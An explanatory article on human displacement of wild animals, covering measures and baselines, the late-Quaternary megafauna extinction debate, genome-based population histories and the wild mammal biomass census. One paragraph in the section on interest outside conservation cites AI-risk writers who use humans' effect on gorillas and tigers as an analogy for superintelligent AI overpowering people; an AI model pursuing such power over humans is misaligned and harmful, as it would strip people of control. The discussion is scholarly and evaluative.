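# How far humans have displaced wild animals and their habitats

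## What displacement means and how it can be measured

Human displacement of wild animals is the fall in their numbers, range or habitat as people, livestock and human land use take up space and resources. People have caused it by hunting, turning forest and grassland into fields and pasture, draining wetlands, and introducing rats, goats and other animals to places that had none. Human influence on ecosystems goes back many thousands of years, so researchers study it through archaeology and fossils as well as ecology. One indication of the present extent of displacement is that wild mammals, on land and at sea, make up about 5% of the mass of all mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Humans, livestock and pets make up the rest.

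Displacement is broader than extinction. A species can lose most of its range and population and still survive for centuries in a few reserves. The term applies whether or not the animals move elsewhere. When a forest becomes a field, some of its animals may move into the forest next door, but that forest usually has occupants already, and many of the newcomers die or fail to breed. A decline counts as displacement only if human activity caused it. Drought, disease and natural shifts in climate also reduce animal numbers, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a count alone. They also need evidence such as the timing of the decline or a comparison with a similar place that people left alone.

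### Four quantities

*How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* points out that the loss of living nature has no single global measure comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. It adds that the available measures capture different things and may respond differently to the same pressure. Bhalla and Loring (2026), in *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons*, a review of monitoring on farmland, note that the measures also vary because what researchers report depends partly on what they had the resources to collect. Most of the evidence on displacement concerns the mass of animals, the area of habitat, the size of populations and the number of species.

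A group's biomass is the total mass of its living members. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of animals by their average body mass, and usually give it in million tonnes (Mt) of wet weight, the weight of the live animal. Some papers instead give the mass of carbon, which is about a sixth of the wet weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) explains that mass allows a comparison between species of very different body size. A headcount treats one mouse as equal to one elephant, and small animals so outnumber large ones that the total is mostly a count of small animals. But a few heavy or very numerous species dominate total biomass, so a hundred rare bat species could disappear without visibly changing it, and a boom in deer could offset the loss of a scarcer species.

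Habitat area is a useful measure because satellites can map it over the whole planet. However, they mostly map vegetation, which may have few animals in it. Bhalla and Loring give the example of a plantation of trees and crops that a farmer sprays with pesticide. It would score well for structure and connectedness but have hardly any insects or insect-eating birds and bats. Hunters can also empty a forest of animals while leaving the canopy intact. Habitat area can also underestimate wildlife, since some wild species live well on farmland. Nor does total area show how the habitat is arranged. In a small patch, deaths may outnumber births year after year, with the population kept up only by arrivals from a larger patch nearby. If someone clears the land between the two, the animals in the small patch die out, even though its area has not changed.

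Population size is the most direct of the four measures, because it concerns the animals themselves. It also gives the earliest warning, since a population may already be too small to sustain itself and yet take decades to disappear, a delay that ecologists call extinction debt. But researchers count only some animals in some places. The Living Planet Index, which averages the proportional change in monitored vertebrate populations since 1970, has no data on insects or other invertebrates, and much of its data comes from Europe and North America, as *LIFE*, a paper on a rival measure, notes. The index's makers adjust for this imbalance statistically. Some populations also rise and fall by orders of magnitude from natural causes, so a short series of counts may record only the rise.

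The number of species is the easiest of the four measures to explain, and global extinction is permanent. But the count does not change until the last animal of a species dies. *Circling the drain* argues that focusing on lists of extinct species makes present losses look slow, when most of the damage is the disappearance of populations within species that still exist. The Weizmann Institute notes that a species may become too scarce to fill its ecological role long before it goes extinct, for instance when too few fruit-eaters remain to spread a tree's seeds. Within a single region, the count can mislead even more, since widespread newcomers may replace local specialists one for one. Public discussion often conflates these measures. *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* notes that some large studies of insects found fewer species as well as fewer individuals,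 while others found that the number of species was stable.

### An invented island

An imaginary island of 1,000 square kilometres, all of it forest, shows how far the four can diverge. It has ten species of wild mammal. Two are large, with 500 animals each and an average body mass of 200 kg. The other eight are mice and shrews, with a million animals in all, divided equally among the species and averaging 50 grams. Settlers clear half the forest and hunt both large species down to a tenth of their former numbers. The small species do well on spilled grain, and each population grows by half. No species dies out.

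After the settlers came, the total weight of the large animals fell from 200 tonnes to 20, while that of the small ones rose from 50 to 75.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of wild mammals | 250 tonnes | 95 tonnes | −62% |
| Area of forest | 1,000 km² | 500 km² | −50% |
| Number of wild mammals | 1,001,000 | 1,500,100 | +50% |
| Number of species | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every line is correct, but a writer could quote the figure for mass to call the settlement a disaster or the figure for species to call it harmless.

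The same counts can show a rise or a fall, depending on how they are combined. The 50% increase comes from counting every animal equally, so the mice determine the result. An index of the Living Planet type gives every population equal weight and averages the proportional changes. On the island, two species changed by a factor of 0.1 and eight by a factor of 1.5. The usual average for such factors is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product: (0.1² × 1.5⁸)^(1/10) ≈ 0.87, a fall of 13%. If the island's biologists had monitored only the two large species, as they might well have done, they would have reported a fall of 90%.

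A low wild share of mammal mass does not establish how many wild animals have gone, because adding people and livestock also lowers the share. Suppose the island now also holds 10,000 people, averaging 50 kg across adults and children, and 5,000 cattle of 400 kg each. Together they weigh 2,500 tonnes, so the wild share is 95 out of 2,595 tonnes, a little under 4%. But even if the settlers had harmed no wild animals, the share would still have dropped from 100% to about 9%. Measuring the loss requires the absolute mass of wild mammals at two dates.

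The best measure depends on the question. For displacement, the species count is the weakest of the four, because nearly all of the displacement can happen before the count changes.

### Baselines

Researchers measure losses against an earlier date or state, called the baseline, and four baselines are common in this subject. Studies of fossils and ancient populations often go back about 50,000 years, to a time when modern humans were spreading beyond Africa. Lists of extinct species commonly begin in 1500; the best known is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) uses a baseline from the early industrial era. The Living Planet Index starts in 1970.

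The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of quantity. Suppose the invented island had 1,000 large animals before settlement, 150 in 1970, 80 in 2000 and 100 today. The population has fallen by 90% since settlement and by a third since 1970, but has risen by 25% since 2000. A late baseline leaves out the animals people had already removed, which on the island was 850 of the original 1,000 by 1970.

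In *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017) measured how late baselines tend to be in Europe, which has some of the oldest and most intensive wildlife monitoring in the world. They compared the starting dates of monitoring schemes in three databases with the historical growth of the main human pressures on wildlife. Only about one scheme in eight began before 1950, and half began in 1990 or later. The large majority started after the pressures had passed half of their present level, or had peaked and begun to fall. Nearly half the schemes monitored birds and mammals, while 1% monitored molluscs. The comparison assumes that every scheme ran without a break once it started, which makes the data look better than they are, because the average scheme in the largest database lasted about 15 years. The gap between the growth of these pressures and the start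 of monitoring is presumably wider in regions where monitoring began later still.

Late baselines leave out most of the history of displacement, but earlier ones are less precise. Nobody counted animals 50,000 years ago, so estimates for that time rest on bones, genetic traces and assumptions about how many animals a given landscape could feed. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* traces one such estimate, of the mass of wild mammals before the prehistoric extinctions, from a 2008 calculation into later papers and then into the press. The scientist who made it described choosing "the most reasonable input parameters", and a later paper that used it warned that such values are very hard to estimate. Media and campaigning organisations largely dropped the warning. An early baseline also falls in a different climate, in this case an ice age,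 so a comparison with the present mixes the effects of people with those of warming. It is therefore sensible to look at several baselines and state the date of each.

Shifting baseline syndrome, a concept from fisheries science, is the tendency of each generation to take the state of nature it grew up with as normal and measure later change from there. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies that compared people of different ages, with 77 measures of perception between them. The direction was clear in 64 of these measures, and in 55 of the 64 older people held the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more deterioration.

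That is good evidence that the pattern is common, but much of it does not concern wild animals. More than half of the measures dealt with climate change and only five with biodiversity loss, of which three fit the pattern and two were unclear. Of the 23 measures on depleted natural resources, mostly fish, 22 fit the pattern, but Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries studies without a clear result were never published. The evidence is also partly indirect, because some studies asked people how much change they had noticed. A fisherman of seventy has had more years to notice change than one of twenty-five, even if the younger man's idea of the past is accurate.

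Official targets can show the same shift. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, a British government adviser, set restoration objectives in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The committee used data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century. Bhalla and Loring explain that if every new project takes the present state as its baseline, each can report a gain while the region as a whole keeps declining. They do not conclude that a recent baseline is always wrong. It suits a farmer who wants to know whether a hedge has brought back birds, but it is wrong for judging how much people have displaced in total.

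### Interest outside conservation

The record also interests people outside conservation, because it is the largest known case of capability asymmetry, a large gap between two species in the power to shape the environment and to win conflicts over resources. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence cite it for this reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, to warn about machines more intelligent than people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses tigers and gorillas to give the same warning. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". An essay in the magazine Noema questions the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. Anyone who makes the comparison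 relies on some belief about what happened to the animals, though whether the comparison holds is a separate question.

That belief often takes the form of a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is the reference class. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. If only events that killed 10% count, the rate drops to 0.2%. People usually object that the present differs too much from the past for such figures to mean anything. The rate also depends on what one counts, as it does on the invented island. With all ten mammals as the reference class and extinction as the outcome, the base rate is zero. If the outcome is instead the loss of nine-tenths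 of a population, the rate is two in ten, and for large mammals alone it is two in two. All ten species also met the same settlers, so they are evidence about only one settlement.

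## Fossils and genomes: losses before written records

To study losses going back 50,000 years, researchers rely mainly on the bones of species that disappeared and the DNA of species that survived. Both indicate a severe loss of large land animals, or megafauna. Most palaeontologists use that word for species weighing at least 45 kg, but the review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) includes species with a typical adult weight of at least 10 kg. The late Quaternary here means roughly the last 50,000 years, though the review's list of mammals goes back 129,000 years.

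The loss was heaviest among megaherbivores, plant-eating land mammals with a mean adult mass of 1,000 kg or more. Of 57 species, only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two relatives of cattle. The other 46 included mammoths, giant ground sloths, giant armadillos and a giant marsupial. Sabre-toothed cats and other large predators also died out, as did many large birds that had scavenged the carcasses. Very few mammal species weighing between 1 and 9 kg disappeared.

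In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted 6,065 mammal species of all sizes alive 126,000 years ago and 5,714 today, a fall of about 6%, compared with 81% for the megaherbivores. Svenning and colleagues doubt that the fossil record exaggerates this difference. Large bones survive better than small ones, but the researchers argue that large animals were also rarer, which would have the opposite effect, and that the record of such recent times is unusually complete. They describe the bias of these extinctions towards large animals as unique in the last 66 million years.

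Losses also varied by region. They were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, heavier in northern Eurasia, and heavier still in the Americas, which lost all their elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses. Australia and New Guinea lost nearly all their large animals.

### Dates of loss and of human arrival

The losses happened at very different times in different places. The table compares Svenning and colleagues' dates for the main losses with the dates of human arrival that Andermann and colleagues used. The last column shows when the rate of mammal extinction first rose, according to Andermann and colleagues' statistical model. All dates are in years before the present.

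| Region | Human arrival | Main losses of large animals | First rise in extinction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 65,000–44,000 | 60,000–40,000 (with New Guinea) | 65,000–44,000 |
| North America | 24,000–12,000 | began 20,000–15,000, some as late as 7,000–5,000 | 21,000–11,000 |
| South America | 24,000–12,000 | began 20,000–15,000, some as late as 7,000–5,000 | 35,000–8,000 |
| Caribbean | 7,000–4,000 | about 4,000 | 15,000–5,000 |
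| Madagascar | 10,000–4,000 | about 1,000 | 4,700–1,400 |

Australia lost its large animals tens of thousands of years before Madagascar did, and people also reached it that much earlier, which suggests a link. But the date ranges are wide. The South American range spans 27,000 years, so it would overlap with human arrival under almost any theory. For Australia, an alternative version of the model with a single rise in the last few centuries also fitted the data.

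The range is wide partly because the last fossil of a species almost never comes from its last living member. Andermann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how often each species left fossils. If a species left 11 fossils over 50,000 years, the average gap between them is 5,000 years, so it probably survived for about 5,000 years after the youngest one. They used this method to draw 100 possible extinction dates for each of 351 extinct species, and included the uncertainty in those dates in the rest of the analysis.

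### How one genome yields a population history

Fossils show that a species disappeared but give only a rough idea of how its numbers changed. For living species, geneticists can reconstruct those changes from the DNA of a single animal, usually with a method called the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent (PSMC).

A mammal carries two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. At any point in the genome, both copies descend from a single copy in an ancestor. Both have collected mutations since then, so the number of differences between them indicates how long ago that ancestor lived. If μ is the chance of a mutation per DNA letter per generation, and the ancestor lived t generations ago, the expected share of letters that differ is 2μt. With μ at 1 in 100 million and t at 10,000 generations, about 2 letters in 10,000 differ.

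Chromosomes exchange pieces whenever an animal makes eggs or sperm, so neighbouring stretches of DNA often have ancestors of different ages. A single genome therefore provides many thousands of separate dates. The boundaries between stretches can't be seen directly, so PSMC uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for inferring a series of unseen states from observations. It infers the age of the ancestor at each point along the genome from where the two copies differ. A long run without differences suggests a recent ancestor.

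The ages then give the population size, because two copies tend to trace back to a more recent common ancestor in a small population. In an idealised population of N animals that mate at random, the chance that two separate copies reach their common ancestor in any one generation is 1/(2N). Over 1,000 generations, about 39% of the pairs that are still separate will do so if N is 1,000, but only about 5% if N is 10,000. PSMC estimates N for each window of time from the share of common ancestors that fall within it. The last step converts generations into years, using an estimated mutation rate and generation time. Errors in these estimates shift the whole curve, so if the true mutation rate is half the assumed one, all the population sizes and dates double.

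The resulting N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the observed genetic diversity. Wild populations usually have seven to ten times as many animals as their effective size. The estimated effective size can also fall while the number of animals stays the same. If a species lives in separate herds that seldom mix, the two copies in one animal will often share a recent ancestor within its own herd, while the remaining pairs share a much older one. This makes the curve fall towards the present.

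### Declines among the survivors

Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used PSMC to estimate how the populations of 139 living species changed while many other large animals died out. The smallest species was a 22 kg kangaroo. The trend was clearly downward in 126 species, or 91%, even though the extinctions left the survivors with fewer competitors for food. Only the springbok's estimated trend was upward, and it was indistinguishable from zero. Larger species declined more steeply, just as larger species were more likely to go extinct.

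The 91% figure covers each species' whole curve, which for most species spans the last 2.6 million years. To date the decline, Bergman and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the curves for each region. The bend fell between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region, and at about 50,000 years ago globally. In the global fit, effective size dropped by about 3% from 1 million to 50,000 years ago, and by a further 89% since.

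They then tested whether climate could account for this. They fitted models based on temperature and rainfall to the population sizes from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and used the models to predict the sizes since. The predictions matched until about 75,000 years ago, then became steadily worse, with the largest errors in the last 25,000 years. In a second test, they compared 32 models by how well each predicted data points left out of the fitting. The best model included only human arrival, with a decline that gradually accelerated afterwards. Adding climate to a model based on human arrival improved its fit to the data used to build it but worsened its predictions of the data left out, a common sign of overfitting.

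This is good evidence that the usual ice-age climate swings do not explain the decline, but weaker evidence that people do. The human variable was little more than a date of arrival in each region, so a model built on it will fit any species that declined late, whatever the cause. The climate variables were worldwide averages, which would miss a regional drought. In the Americas, the decline also began before people are known to have arrived. Bergman and colleagues suggest that cooling may have started it, or that people arrived earlier than the accepted dates. They also doubt that separated herds explain the pattern, because 139 species with such different habits would hardly have split up in the same way within one short period. This makes coincidence unlikely, but does not rule out a shared cause, such as ice or people, that broke up many ranges at once.

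Bergman and colleagues also estimated the total loss. For living species whose genomes they had, they compared recent effective population size with the IUCN's present head count and applied the ratio to earlier periods. For all other species, including extinct ones, they estimated numbers from body mass. They arrived at about 1.1 billion large mammals of 457 species in the period before 100,000 years ago, compared with 80 million of 260 species today. The number of animals fell by 93%, their biomass by 95% and the energy they use each day by 92%.

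These percentages run up to today's head counts, so they include later losses to guns and farming, though they are often read as a measure of prehistoric loss. The absolute numbers are very uncertain. When Bergman and colleagues recalibrated the ratio with old estimates of 30 million bison in North America and 27 million African elephants, the early total rose from 1.1 billion animals to 95 billion. Another comparison in the same paper needs no such scaling. Head counts should be several times the effective size, yet for 49 of 99 species the present head count is below the effective size of the distant past.

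### The case for people

Andermann and colleagues modelled the extinction rate of mammals as depending on one variable at a time, such as human population size or global temperature, and simulated species losses over 126,000 years. They then compared each simulation with recorded extinctions and subtracted the average percentage error from 100 to get an accuracy score.

| Variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
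| Area of land occupied by people | 97% |
| Human population | 96% |
| Human population and temperature together | 96% |
| Global temperature | 64% |
| Rate of temperature change | 60% |
| None (constant extinction rate) | 59% |

The 96% means that the simulated losses were off by 4% on average, not that people caused 96% of the extinctions. A model that ignores all causes already scores 59%. Human numbers and extinctions both rose towards the present, so many other things that rose over the same period would also have scored well. The result for climate is more informative, because temperature swung widely during those 126,000 years but predicted extinctions no better than the constant rate did. Andermann and colleagues add that extinction rates in Australia and the Americas did not rise before people arrived, and that rates on other continents did not rise at the same time, although a worldwide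 change in climate should have raised them together.

Svenning and colleagues compare the last ice age with earlier ones, which brought larger ice sheets, deeper cooling and equally abrupt swings in climate. Those earlier ice ages caused extinctions among trees and molluscs rather than large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived through all of these changes, in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until about 10,000 years ago. More local evidence comes from certain fungi that grow on dung, whose spores in lake mud are a rough guide to how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. At one Australian site, the spores declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable, and in parts of North America they declined before the sharp cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago. Mastodon tusks also show that the animals were maturing at a younger age in their last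 thousand years, which suggests that they were well fed.

Hunting would also explain why large animals, which breed slowly, suffered most. If a population of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 6%, it shrinks by about 1% a year, and only about 66 remain after 500 years. Hares could easily make up the same losses. According to Svenning and colleagues, computer models of hunting reach a similar result for real species. They argue that hunting pressure lasted for thousands of years, and reject the old idea of a rapid slaughter. The review and the genome study share several authors, including Svenning and Bergman, so they are not fully independent.

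### The case for climate

The dispute is sharpest over North America, which lost at least 37 genera, about 80% of its large mammals, near the end of the last ice age. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) tested whether animal numbers there followed human numbers or temperature. It used counts of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate population sizes, assuming that larger populations leave more remains, such as mammoth bones or human hearths.

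A radiocarbon date is a range, so a bone might belong to any of several centuries. Earlier researchers had added up the probability curves of all the dates, which mixes up changes in the number of bones with uncertainty about their ages. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many alternative sequences of counts, each compatible with the dates, and ran the statistical test on all of them. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, but animal numbers fell when the Greenland ice record indicates colder conditions. The pattern held when they extended the period to 20,000–10,000 years ago.

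They also cite older evidence that bison and some other animals lost genetic diversity before people arrived, that many species shrank in body size or shifted their range, and that a species of spruce died out, which hunters can hardly have caused.

The strength of the main result depends on whether dated remains reflect population size. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same dates with the older method and linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate. Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022) criticized the use of such counts in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*. If the counts are poor, a real effect of hunting could easily be absent from them. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) restated the original finding in their reply. In *Did climate change drive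 the extinction of North America’s megafauna?*, an article for general readers, Stewart and colleagues write that people may still have cut populations off from one another or finished off animals already in decline.

Researchers who attribute the extinctions to climate disagree about which change caused them. Stewart and colleagues point to cooling, while others blame rapid warming, drought or the spread of bogs. Svenning and colleagues consider such explanations weak because they think any theory must account for the losses worldwide. Many archaeologists and geologists think each species may have its own history, which a global analysis built on poor dates will miss. About a third of Australia's extinct large animals have no direct dates.

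*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 360 papers. Of these, 23% named people as the main cause of the extinctions, 23% named climate, and 20% named a mixture; most of the others named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured people over climate by 36% to 17%, while those in journals on the recent geological past favoured climate over people by 31% to 15%. Most archaeology papers did not choose between the two. These counts cannot establish the cause, but they show that Svenning and colleagues' confidence is not the general view.

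*Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, a 2026 conference abstract by Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, describes a computer model of about 2,000 land mammals, including humans, that compete with and prey on one another as the climate changes. In the simulations, the coldest part of the ice age made conditions worse for large animals, and the spread of modern humans then drove mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction. The abstract gives no figures for how much climate and humans each contributed, and the results of such a model depend heavily on how many animals its hunters are assumed to kill.

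### Kill sites and diets

Archaeologists know of fewer kill sites than one might expect if people hunted these animals to extinction. North America has 15 well-documented sites where spear points made by the Clovis people about 13,000 years ago lie with the remains of mammoths or their relatives. Australia and New Guinea have no known kill sites. Metin Eren and four other researchers argued in July 2026 that even the Clovis sites are uncertain, because archaeologists cannot tell a mammoth that people hunted from one they found dead and butchered. According to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, they think that Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged, but that the sites do not support a human role in the extinctions.

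Defenders of the hunting theory reply that few bones survive for 13,000 years and that few sites of any kind date from that time. Wolfe, Broughton and Rath (2016), in *A Foraging Theory Perspective on the Paleoindian Exploitation of North American Megafauna*, object to a comparison in which extinct species appear at Clovis sites less often than surviving ones, because its counts cover very different lengths of time. Researchers still disagree on how many kill sites the theory requires.

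In a study published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues reconstructed diets at 50 early sites from Alaska to South America. They identified the animal bones, multiplied the number of animals by the edible meat on each, and compared the result with the animals expected to have lived nearby. Megaherbivores supplied 83% to 88% of the food in the three cultures studied, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. Mammoths and ground sloths were rare in the landscape but dominated the sites, while rabbits and mice hardly appeared there. The megaherbivores' share remained high even when the team deliberately inflated the number of small animals.

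The extinctions also happened in sequence. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals of the Clovis period from North America by 12,800 years ago, and giant sloths and elephant relatives from South America about 11,600 years ago. In each region, people arrived and lived alongside the animals for a time before the animals died out. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case for hunting as a major factor, made worse by climate change. Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey* (2026) more cautiously describes the link to extinction as the researchers' speculation.

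Other work supports the idea that people ate large animals that are now extinct. Archaeology's *What Happened to South America’s Megafauna?* reports that these animals made up more than 80% of the bones at 15 South American sites. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) used chemical traces in the remains of an 18-month-old Clovis child to conclude that mammoth was the largest part of the mother's diet. David Meltzer, one of Eren's co-authors, responds that eating maggots could have given her the same chemical signature.

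The diet studies strongly suggest that the first Americans often ate large animals. They do not show how many of these animals people killed, because scavenged meat leaves the same bones at a camp as hunted meat.

### Islands as repeated first arrivals

Islands provide a better test, because people reached them at many different times. If climate were the main cause, neighbouring islands and mainlands should have lost their animals together. Svenning and colleagues list losses of large animals about 13,000 years ago on the Channel Islands of California, 7,500 years ago in Sardinia, 3,000 in New Caledonia, 1,000 in Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand. Most of these losses happened in the relatively stable climate since the last ice age. Many of the animals lost on islands were smaller than those lost on the continents, but they were still mainly the largest species present.

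New Zealand is the clearest case. Polynesians settled it in about the thirteenth century, and within a few generations the moa, giant flightless birds with no land mammal predators, were gone. A 2025 review by Stewart and colleagues cites genetic work that found moa populations were stable until the collapse, so an earlier decline does not explain their extinction. Nearly all the island papers in that review identify people as the main cause, but opinion remains deeply divided on Australia and the Americas.

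Madagascar lost its giant, flightless elephant birds, along with giant lemurs and pygmy hippopotamuses. People may have reached the island between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, thousands of years before the main losses. Some researchers connect those losses with the later spread of farming, forest clearance and livestock. Others doubt the early arrival dates. If the early dates are right, human arrival alone did not wipe out the animals, and what people did later mattered more. The Caribbean has lost about half of its 92 native mammal species, though the estimated first rise in its extinction rate may have begun before people arrived.

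These repeated arrivals are more informative than a single one, but they are not fully independent, because settlers on different Pacific islands brought similar tools, crops and animals. Rats or dogs could harm ground-nesting birds that nobody hunted. The known losses are also a minimum, since they leave out any species that died out before anyone described it and whose bones did not survive. Bird bones are thin and break easily, and a species confined to one small island could leave fossils only there.

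## Estimates of the mass of wild mammals, livestock and people

Bones and genomes give only rough numbers for the distant past, but estimates for the present can start from counts of living animals. In 2023 Greenspoon and colleagues, based mainly at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, used such counts to estimate the mass of all wild mammals and compare it with that of livestock and people. Our World in Data took its figure of 5% for the wild share of mammal mass from this study.

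### How the census works

Typical body weights are available for most mammals, but the team found global population estimates for only 392 land species, about 6% of the total. Of these estimates, 382 came from the IUCN's Red List. The team searched elsewhere for the other ten species, including the white-tailed deer, because the Red List gave no total population for them and each species was likely to have a large total mass. The 392 species had an estimated combined mass of about 12 Mt.

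The team had to infer the populations of another 4,413 species. They divided the population of each of the 392 species by the area of its range to get an average density. They then trained a support vector regression, a statistical method that learns from examples, to predict density from five properties: body mass, range size, Red List category, taxonomic order (such as rodents or bats) and position in the food chain. They left out range size for species under 1 kg because they suspected the examples did not represent small mammals with large ranges.

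The model converts density into total mass by multiplying it by the area of suitable habitat and the average weight of an animal. That average is 0.8 times the adult weight, assuming that 60% of the animals are adults and the rest weigh half as much. For example, an antelope species might have 2 million square kilometres of suitable habitat, a predicted density of one animal per 2 square kilometres, and an adult weight of 50 kg. The model would then give 1 million animals averaging 40 kg, or 0.04 Mt.

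The team tested the model by hiding a tenth of the known species, predicting their densities from the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. The typical error was a factor of about five for the main model and about ten for the version without range size.

Errors this large would also make the total too low if left uncorrected. The model predicts the logarithm of density, so it is about as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, and the underestimates miss more animals than the overestimates add. If it predicts 100 animals and the true number is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, the average is 505. The team therefore multiplied each prediction by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the typical error on the logarithmic scale. For the main model, σ is 1.7 and the factor is about 4. For the small mammals, σ is 2.3 and the factor is about 14. The estimate of about 10 Mt for the 4,413 modelled species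 depends heavily on this correction, so it is much less certain than the 12 Mt from population estimates.

The census leaves out about 1,500 known species of land mammals because nobody has mapped their ranges well enough. The team assumed that these species are too rare to add much to the total. It also left out the house mouse and the two common rats, which live at high densities in cities. The team didn't need a model for marine mammals, since global population estimates cover 72 of the 121 species and partial estimates cover 23 more.

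The team estimated the mass of livestock by multiplying head counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by typical weights in each region. For people, they multiplied the world population by an average weight of 50 kg across adults and children.

### What mammals weigh today

| Group | Mass | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 Mt | 13–38 Mt |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 Mt | 20–80 Mt |
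| Livestock | 630 Mt | not given |
| People | 390 Mt | not given |

The four groups total 1,080 Mt, of which wild mammals make up 60 Mt, or 5.6%. Without marine mammals such as whales and seals, which together weigh twice as much as all wild land mammals, the wild share is 20 out of 1,040 Mt, or about 2%. Writers quote both percentages.

The wild share ranges from about 3% (33 of 1,053 Mt), if both wild totals are at the bottom of their intervals, to about 10% (118 of 1,138 Mt), if both are at the top. Our World in Data's claim that the share is far below 10% whatever the assumptions is slightly too strong, although both totals are unlikely to be at the top at once.

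The livestock figure is uncertain. Greenspoon and colleagues put the world's cattle alone at 420 Mt, but Vaclav Smil, in a column for IEEE Spectrum (2017), put them at about 600 Mt by multiplying 1.5 billion cattle by an average of 400 kg. For a herd of that size, 420 Mt would mean an average of 280 kg. Cattle weights vary widely, from nearly 600 kg for an American beef cow at slaughter to less than 230 kg for a Brazilian one. Smil's cattle figure would lower wild mammals' share of total mammal mass from 5.6% to 4.8%. His estimate for people, 370 Mt in 2015, is close to the census estimate.

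The world's dogs weigh about 20 Mt, as much as all wild land mammals, and domestic pigs weigh about 40 Mt, as much as all marine mammals. Wild land mammals amount to about 3 kg per person.

Ten species make up about 40% of the mass of wild land mammals. The white-tailed deer of the Americas has the largest total mass, at 2.7 Mt for 45 million animals, followed by the wild boar at 1.9 Mt and the African savanna elephant at 1.3 Mt for half a million animals. The other seven are four deer species, two kangaroo species and the warthog. Species under 1 kg make up more than 95% of all individuals but a fifth of the mass. Bats account for two-thirds of individuals and less than a tenth of the mass.

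Several of the species with the most total mass do well around people. Deer have probably benefited from the decline of wolves, and the boar figure includes feral pigs in Australia and North America. Part of the 20 Mt is therefore a result of human influence, so the total makes the losses among other species look smaller than they were.

### The dispute over the counts

According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild* (2025), the ecologist Luca Santini and colleagues argued that Red List population figures are unsuitable for estimating biomass. They preferred to multiply densities measured in the field at particular sites by the range of each species. For just 158 species, this gave 55 Mt, more than twice the census total for all 4,805 species.

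Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, objected that about 85% of the 55 Mt came from ten large, closely monitored species, for which the method gives impossible numbers. It implies ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have found in long-term counts, and 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia, where the census found fewer than one per person. The Australian surveys behind the census cover only areas open to commercial hunting, so the true number may be higher, but it is unlikely to be 20 per person.

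Measured local densities are generally higher than the average across a species' range because researchers tend to study animals where they are common. If an antelope lives at 10 per square kilometre in reserves that cover 5% of its range, and at 0.5 per square kilometre elsewhere, its average density is about 1 per square kilometre. Applying the reserve density to the whole range would overestimate the population about tenfold. Some of the measurements that Santini's team used also date from the 1970s, before many populations declined.

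This answer is convincing for wildebeest and kangaroos but less so for small mammals, because nobody has a reliable global count of most mice or bats to check either method against. The 148 species in Santini's calculation other than the ten disputed ones weigh only about 8 Mt together, so the disagreement about the total mostly concerns a few large animals.

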